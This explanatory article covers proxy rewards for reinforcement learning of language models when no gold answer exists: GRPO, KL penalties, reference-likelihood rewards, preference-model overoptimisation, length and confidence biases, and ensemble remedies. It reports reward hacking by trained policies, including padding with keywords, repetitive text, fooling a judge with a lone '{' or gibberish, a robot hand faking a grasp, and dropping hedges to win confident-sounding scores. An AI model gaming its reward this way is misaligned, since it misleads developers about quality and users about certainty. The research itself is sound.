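# Preference models and majority votes as rewards in reinforcement learning without gold answers

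## What a gold answer does in training, and what can stand in for it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its responses and making the high-scoring ones more probable. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check each response against a gold answer, one already known to be correct. In mathematics the gains have been large. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that one model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during such training.

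Most of what people ask a language model to write, such as essays, translations and medical advice, has no gold answer that it can be checked against and marked right or wrong. To train on these tasks, developers use a proxy reward, which is a score that stands in for the quality they want.

### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. This distribution is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. One training step works as follows.

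1. The trainer takes a prompt and samples several responses from the policy. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts to one prompt form a group.
2. A reward function gives each rollout a number.
3. An optimiser changes $\theta$ slightly, so that rollouts with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less so.

Each training step starts from the policy updated in the previous step. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step and ran 10,400 steps. That is about 5.3 million rollouts, far more than people could grade by hand.

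How far should each rollout move the policy? A common rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The optimiser raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. A clipping rule keeps any single update small.

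Suppose two of eight attempts at a problem are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used measured solve rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems to estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight.

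*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends not dividing by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. The division also erases the scale of the rewards, which matters more for proxies than for gold answers. Two rollouts with scores of 7.1 and 7.2 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1, so the policy is pushed just as hard even if the difference of 0.1 is only noise in the grader.

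Many training runs also charge the policy for moving away from where it began. The quantity to maximise is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The number $\beta$ sets the price of movement. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives for a single prompt as

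$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that were improbable under the starting policy. Its weight $\beta$ is usually small: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the starting policy with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy moved more than how far it moved in total.

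### What the gold answer supplies

For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer from a marked place in the response, compares it with the gold answer, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it runs the code against tests. The reward depends only on the response and the gold answer or tests, so the same response to a problem gets the same reward throughout training, however much the policy changes.

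Some developers drop the KL penalty when they have gold answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, whereas the accuracy of a rule-based check doesn't depend on staying close to such text. DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward models in its reasoning training because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs.

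Even in mathematics, checking an answer against a gold answer can fail. A strict string comparison rejects "1.6" when the key has "8/5". Better software handles that case, but *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its automatic scorer could not verify at least 40% of about 22,000 training problems, many of which had symbolic expressions as answers. A language model can judge whether two answers are equivalent instead, but in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy in training got such a model to accept a single "{" or a long run of meaningless text. Accuracy fell and the run eventually collapsed. A gold answer therefore gives much less protection when a learned model does the comparing.

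Comparing a response with a gold answer does not work for open-ended writing. A sentence has many good translations, and an answer key holds only one or a few of them. Medical advice has to do several things, such as naming the likely cause, warning of danger signs and saying when to see a doctor, and a response may do only some of them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues that a single right-or-wrong mark is too coarse for instruction-following tasks in general. For an essay, there may be no agreed list of requirements.

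*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) notes that exact matching gives zero reward to correct answers in different words. That would be unfair to good responses here, but the larger problem is that the policy would not change. Practically no rollout will reproduce a reference essay word for word, so every reward in the group is 0, which makes every advantage 0.

### The substitutes

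Six kinds of proxy reward can replace the check. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) collects the formulas in use for votes and confidence. The table gives the simplest version of each.

| Substitute | Reward for one rollout | What it needs besides prompts | Does the reward change as the policy learns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Score from a model of people's choices between pairs of responses, usually the Bradley–Terry model, which turns score differences into choice probabilities | Many comparisons | No |
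| Judge | Written verdict of a language model, converted into a number | A capable model and instructions for it | No, if the judge is a separate, frozen model |
| Rubric | Weighted share of a prompt's criteria that a judge marks as met | A list of criteria for each prompt, and a judge | No, on the same condition |
| Vote among rollouts | 1 if the final answer is the most frequent in the group, otherwise 0, as in test-time reinforcement learning | Answers short enough to count | Yes |
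| The policy's own confidence | For example, the average log-probability that the policy gives to the tokens of its response | Nothing | Yes |
| Likelihood of a reference text | Probability that the policy gives to a written reference after its own reasoning | A reference text for each prompt | Yes, though the text itself stays fixed |

Preference models, judges and rubrics provide an assessment of quality from outside the policy, but they require comparisons, criteria or computing time. A vote or a confidence score requires almost none of these, but it adds no information about correctness beyond what the policy already has. Accordingly, He and colleagues describe training on such rewards as sharpening preferences the model had from the start.

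### Rewards from the likelihood of a reference text

Many datasets contain one good response to each prompt even where no program can check others against it. VeriFree, a method from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, uses such a response as follows. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ and stops. The trainer appends the reference answer $y^*$ and reads off the probability $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$ that the policy gives to it. That probability is the reward, so reasoning earns more when it makes the reference answer a more natural continuation. If only one string counts as correct, the reward equals the average that exact matching would give over all the answers the policy might have sampled:

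$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The objective is therefore the same as with a gold answer, and the estimate is less noisy because the trainer does not have to sample an answer. On MMLU-Pro, a test across many academic subjects, VeriFree took a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 33.3% to 46.9%, against 47.0% for training with a learned verifier.

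Those answers were short, and the method fails on long ones. If a reference has 200 tokens and the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, the product is less than one in a billion. VeriFree does not divide by the standard deviation, so such a small reward produces a very small update. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the usual remedy is to take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (about −21 in this example).

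JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, raises the average log-probability of the reference over sampled pieces of reasoning. By Jensen's inequality, which gives the method its name, this average is never greater than the reference's overall log-probability, so raising it raises a lower bound on the overall value. JEPO also trains the policy directly on the reference text, and without that part it made little progress on proofs. With both parts, it gave unseen reference proofs a higher likelihood than did ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which only trains the model to reproduce the references. Tang and colleagues did not grade any proofs that the model wrote.

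Later results are less encouraging. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters. On long answers, VeriFree made essentially no progress with proofs, and log-probability rewards only equalled supervised fine-tuning. They did so by eliminating the reasoning, which shrank in one model from 474 tokens to about 9. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the JEPO runs were about ten times longer, so more compute might change these results. So far, a likelihood reward on long text looks like a compute-intensive way to imitate the reference.

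It also undervalues a good response worded differently from the reference, though how much this matters depends on the alternative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test on general questions in which RLPR, a method that averages the token probabilities of the reference, ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time. A rule-based check did so 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

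*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes a reward, called a "reward chain", from the reference text without using its likelihood. A language model extracts from each reference the key points and the short phrases that express them, about 15% of the text. The content reward measures how many of these phrases a rollout contains in the same order. Small programs, also written by a language model, check style features such as length and formatting, and the final reward is the average of content and style. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, the method averaged 31.1 over five benchmarks of open-ended tasks, compared with 28.8 for a preference model as the reward, 28.3 for a rubric with a judge, and 27.5 for RLPR. Supervised fine-tuning on ten times as much data reached 30.5, so the advantage over plain imitation is small. Language models grade at least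 three of the five benchmarks.

In one variant, Jiang and colleagues counted keywords regardless of order. The policy learned to pad its responses so that they contained more keywords, and the average fell to 17.8.

### Goodhart's law and two kinds of drift

The padded responses are a case of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A proxy tracks quality only across the responses people usually see, and optimisation pushes the model towards responses that score well on the proxy without being good. DeepSeek-AI found that scores from its helpfulness preference model rose while results on programming contests fell, and it used such rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which rollouts that passed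 a check received a bonus for being probable under the starting model. The average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, mostly through repetition, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

In both of these cases the proxy stayed fixed while the policy changed. A preference model's scores are dependable for responses like those it was trained to compare. As training goes on, the policy produces text unlike any of those responses, and the same frozen model has to score it. A KL penalty slows this drift. *DeepSeekMath* describes another remedy, which is to retrain the reward model on fresh rollouts from the current policy, with 10% of older data mixed in. Retraining takes computing time, and if the comparisons come from people, they have to compare the new responses too.

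A proxy computed from the policy's own outputs drifts differently, because it changes as the policy changes. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 12 and three answer 15. The majority vote rewards the five, the update makes 12 more probable, and the next group may split six to two. Eventually all eight answer 12, and the average reward has climbed from 0.63 to 1 whether or not 12 is correct. Retraining the proxy can't fix this, because a vote has no training data to update. He et al. found that rewards of this type, whether based on votes or confidence, first raised accuracy and later lowered it. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness.

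When the reward is reference likelihood, the policy supplies the probability of the reference text, so the same reasoning can earn a different reward a thousand training steps later. But the reference text stays fixed, and the policy cannot raise its reward just by making its rollouts more alike.

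## A reward model trained on comparisons, and what happens when it is optimised hard

A preference model, also called a reward model, measures quality less accurately as the policy drifts from its starting point. How soon this happens depends partly on how the model produces its scores.

### From comparisons to a score

A person reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. A developer trains a language model on many thousands of these choices. The model's last layer is changed to output a single score $r(x, y)$ for the whole response instead of a probability for each possible next token.

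The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training makes the choices in the data as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss to minimise is

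$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

The slope of this loss is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and about 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points higher, so the model learns mostly from pairs that it scores wrongly or nearly equally.

Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no probability and no loss. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states that comparisons identify the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. We therefore can't conclude that a response scoring 7 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 4 on another. We also can't compare scores from two preference models, because training does not constrain the absolute size of the scores, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*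 (2025) notes.

Adding a constant to every score does no harm in reinforcement learning, since GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But when the objective has a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two preference models that rank every pair identically can therefore produce different policies, unless the optimiser first divides the scores by their standard deviation.

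Paul Christiano and colleagues brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. In one early failure, a robotic hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball, an example that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) cite in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used the approach to train a language model to summarise text. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues applied it to general instructions, producing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

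### An experiment with a model in place of the human

To find out when optimisation starts to do harm, a researcher has to measure quality repeatedly as the policy changes. This would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people.

1. A preference model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT work, served as the reference evaluator. Its score counted as true quality.
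2. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. A tenth of the pairs were kept back for testing.
3. Smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. Each one was a proxy.
4. Gao and colleagues then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and had the reference evaluator score the results.

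They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters.

Best-of-$n$ still changes the distribution of responses, and we can calculate by how much. Take a response that scores higher than a fraction $u$ of all the policy's responses. Selection multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ samples all have to score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

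$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). It grows slowly with $n$, reaching about 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 and about 10 for best-of-60,000.

In both cases the proxy's score kept rising, while the reference evaluator's score rose and then fell. Training past that peak is overoptimisation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fit the reference scores:

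$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain over the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy (this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty). The first curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The second has slope $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$, so it peaks when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting these values into the curves gives the height of each peak.

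| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha / \beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Whatever the constants are, best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is $e^2$, about 7.4.

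Gao and colleagues chose these curves because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-$n$ curve has better support, because they chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They found no satisfactory curve for the proxy's own scores.

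Gao and colleagues explain the two constants using two forms of Goodhart's law. In the first, the proxy score is quality plus independent random noise, so selecting high scores partly selects for favourable noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, but it does not fall. In the second, true quality can fall because the proxy is systematically wrong on responses unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training comparisons but stop being better at lengths that only an optimised policy produces. They attribute most of the decline, and so most of $\beta$, to this second type of failure.

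### What changed the peak

In reinforcement learning, larger proxies gave a higher and later peak, because $\beta$ fell smoothly as proxy size increased while $\alpha$ hardly changed.

More comparisons also helped, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 of them, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data was no substitute: four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the test loss at 0.684, against 0.686 after one pass, while 8,000 different comparisons brought it down to 0.655. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

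Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and reference scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They also warn that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that are.

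The result for the KL penalty raises the most doubt about common practice. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the reference score. With the penalty, the policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, so in this setting it worked like early stopping, which a developer could have achieved without a penalty by ending the run earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

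KL divergence was also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, because many changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the reference score. Plotting reference score against proxy score instead showed the two methods to be much more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a higher peak reference score.

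Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons should postpone the decline. If a run covers its distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the formula gives an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$. Gao and colleagues calculated this but did not run the experiment. The gain comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, so retraining would not recover what is lost to random noise.

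The whole design is limited because the experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from its labels, not how far the labels depart from what people want. A riddle in the appendix, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows that the second gap can exist. Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which the reference evaluator scored at 0.48. Best-of-1,000 selected a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a reference score of −0.34, as expected from overoptimisation. But best-of-30,000 selected a sentence about a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", and the reference evaluator scored it at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

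### How much more data can buy

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that with $M$ comparisons and a policy that may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

Their theory treats training as a selection problem. There is a large stock of possible responses, and the quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them relevant. The policy knows the results of $M$ comparisons and picks a relevant response. Its average gain $\Delta$ over a policy that knows nothing about quality then satisfies

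$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two parts, one for each term in the minimum, and the first deals with the distance term. The starting policy picks responses without regard to quality, so the quality of its picks follows the normal distribution. To do better, a policy has to shift probability towards the upper tail, where better responses are increasingly rare. For any positive $t$, a standard inequality gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

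The second part concerns data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and about $2pM$ of those are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected quality is the average. Even a policy that used the data perfectly could do no better than picking the best of about $2pM$ draws, and the expected best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a scheme that compares every pair within a small set of responses and reaches the combined bound up to a constant factor.

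The data-limited bound grows slowly with additional data because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\ln M$ from 10.3 to 12.6 and its square root from 3.21 to 3.55, so the bound rises by about 11%. The next tenfold increase would add about 9%. If $p$ is small, the proportional gain is larger because fewer of the comparisons apply to any one prompt, but it also shrinks with each tenfold increase.

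Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter preference model as the reference evaluator and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the $n$ at which best-of-$n$ performed best and its performance at that $n$.

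For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Peak height therefore clearly grows slowly with $M$, but it is less certain that it grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$ rather than $\log M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better when the labels had no noise.

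The formula's constants are harder to reconcile with the measurements. Best-of-8,192 moves only about 8 nats. If $p = 1$, the data limit would pass that level at about 1,500 comparisons and more data should then make no difference, but the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. Either $p$ is very small or the proxies fall well short of using their data perfectly. Aouad and colleagues also used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, and none of the labels came from people.

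This bound is a ceiling on what $M$ comparisons can support, and it stays flat past $K = \ln(1 + 2pM)$, so it does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Their curves show what happens when a policy keeps optimising against a particular imperfect proxy. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, a proxy that gave every response its expected quality given the data would never cause a decline, because its average score would always equal average true quality. A shortage of data therefore limits how much a developer can gain, while errors in the proxy cause the loss after the peak. More comparisons may reduce those errors, depending on what kind they are.

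### Length and confident tone

The best-documented error in reward models is favouring longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO on three sets of preferences and measured how much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. They grouped responses into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, a set of human judgements on long answers to questions, responses grew from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained with length held constant. On technical questions, 53% of the gain remained.

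They then discarded the preference model and rewarded responses only for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT this policy beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the preference model. The language models that judged these comparisons may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight samples gave even longer answers than the length reward did and won only 48% of the time.

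A preference model learns to favour longer answers partly because they win more often in its training data. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons to remove this pattern, the correlation between score and length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, which means the preference model had mostly learned to favour length.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for the same effect in other features. They rewrote responses to strengthen one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness, and asked three people per pair which version they preferred. The models they tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Preference models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed more than half the time. The likely origin is again a mild imbalance in the data.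 When only one of two responses in a training set used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. (Agreement with the user was another of the features, and the next section takes up a case where it caused trouble in a deployed product.)

Developers have since worked to remove the length bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five preference models on school mathematics, with a short and a long version of each correct answer. An older model favoured the long version, while several newer ones favoured the short version and more often ranked a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was wordy.

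The bias towards confidence has been more consistent. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, every model scored the one stated flatly higher than the one with a hedge, although the hedged answer would serve a reader better.

The preference model in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) seems to penalise doubt rather than reward emphatic language. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human annotators also disliked hedging and did not prefer added certainty, so the model may have learned its labels correctly. However, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that preference models favour responses with an explicit high confidence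 score appended.

The obvious response, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unwanted feature, can make other behaviour worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and a length penalty, using four random seeds for each setting. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Hedges take up words, so a policy penalised for length drops them, and the preference model rewards the result. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

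They also prove that no benchmark based on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, even if the benchmark has access to true quality. The two corrections can match on every response in the set and differ only on responses that the newly trained policy produces. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected preference model and then measuring several features of its output, including those the correction was not meant to change.

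Corrections inside the preference model have had milder side effects so far. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, took the difference as a "length direction", and removed that component before the model computed its score. This cut the link between length and score, while average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Using the corrected model to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems also raised accuracy only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

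Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature loses. Disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Both methods also require a developer to know in advance which feature to correct.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble avoids that requirement. The developer trains several preference models on the same task, and where they disagree, treats the score as unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine $k$ scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ for one response:

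- the mean;
- the worst case, $\min_i r_i$;
- the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores, where $\lambda$ sets the price of disagreement.

Suppose four models give a response about 1.0 and a fifth, which has a flaw that the response exploits, gives it 4.0. The mean is 1.6, so the response beats a better one that gets 1.3 from all five. The worst-case rule ignores the 4.0, and the better response wins by 1.3 to 1.0. The variance rule with $\lambda = 0.5$ also favours the better response, because it subtracts about 0.7 from the first response's mean for disagreement. The mean therefore offers little protection against a single bad member, while the worst-case rule needs only one member to be right and the variance rule needs only enough disagreement among members.

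*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses the term "pessimism" for the general principle that a response should earn less when the preference model is uncertain about it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that the 2023 experiments showed such conservative rules can substantially reduce overoptimisation, particularly when labels are noisy.

The weak point of ensembles is the assumption that their members will disagree when they make errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 result by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error. They attributed this partly to the members all being fine-tuned from the same language model.

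An ensemble can miss the bias against hedging. Fein and colleagues found this bias in all five of their preference models, although these came from several base models and at least two developers. If every member scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged one, the confident answer has the higher minimum score, so the worst-case rule ranks the two wrongly too. The variance between members may also be small. Ensembles deal with chance errors from a single training run, but biases about length and tone come from the comparisons.

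Ensembles also multiply the memory and computing time needed for scoring, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks an estimate of uncertainty from a single model. Caution can backfire when a developer applies it to the policy instead of the score. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed set of preferences, with a stronger pull towards the starting policy, led to more reward hacking when the policy later trained on its own fresh rollouts.

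### Several scores instead of one

Another possible cause is the use of a single score. If a preference model combines accuracy, tone and safety into one score, a policy can raise it through whichever of them is easiest to change. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) keeps several dimensions separate until the last step.

Their preference model gives each response a list of six numbers, which form three pairs. Each pair is a point in a plane. If response $i$ has the point $(a_i, b_i)$ and response $j$ has $(a_j, b_j)$, then $i$ scores

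$$s(i, j) = b_i a_j - a_i b_j$$

against $j$ on that dimension, and $j$ scores the exact opposite against $i$. This allows something that Bradley–Terry scores rule out. Place three responses on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Human preferences sometimes do run in such circles, and no single score per response can represent them.

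The method scores each rollout in a group of eight against the other seven on three dimensions and averages the scores within each dimension. It then converts each dimension's averages into advantages as GRPO does and adds up the three results. Because each dimension is scaled separately, none can dominate just because its numbers are larger. With only one dimension, the procedure reduces to ordinary GRPO.

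At each step, a drift monitor calculates each dimension's share of the variation between rollouts and measures the KL divergence of these shares from their starting values. If the shares began as equal thirds and moved to 65%, 17.5% and 17.5%, the divergence would be about 0.21. When the divergence exceeds 0.2, a controller lowers the weight of the dimension whose share has grown, raises the other weights, and increases the KL penalty by half.

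After three passes over the prompts, an 8-billion-parameter policy had a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general prompts, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry model of the same size trained on the same preference data. Responses also got shorter, at an average length of 1,600 against 1,893.

The ablations suggest that most of the improvement came from the extra dimensions. The win rate was 44.2% with one dimension, 51.9% with two and 56.5% with three, and adding more did not raise it further. Dividing by one shared standard deviation instead of three separate ones lowered the win rate by about 4 points and made responses longer.

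The evidence for the controller is weaker. Without it, the win rate was 52.8% after three passes and 47.8% after five, while the run with the controller held at 56.5%. But after two passes the run without it was ahead, by 55.9% to 54.0%. The drift figures are also puzzling. After three passes without the controller, drift was 0.11, well below the 0.2 at which the controller acts. A controller set to act only at 0.4 should have acted even less often, yet that run scored 55.6%. Either drift was higher in the middle of these runs than at the end, or part of the difference in win rate is ordinary variation between runs. The method also allows the weights of the dimensions to depend on the prompt, but the listed settings give all three the same weight.

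OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judged these comparisons, with no human raters. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are biased by length and style, and AlpacaEval corrects only for length. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three other language models as evaluators, vagueness was among the features on which the models' judgements differed most from people's. A policy could therefore score higher on this benchmark by matching a bias that its preference model and the judge share.

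## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which rewarded user approval

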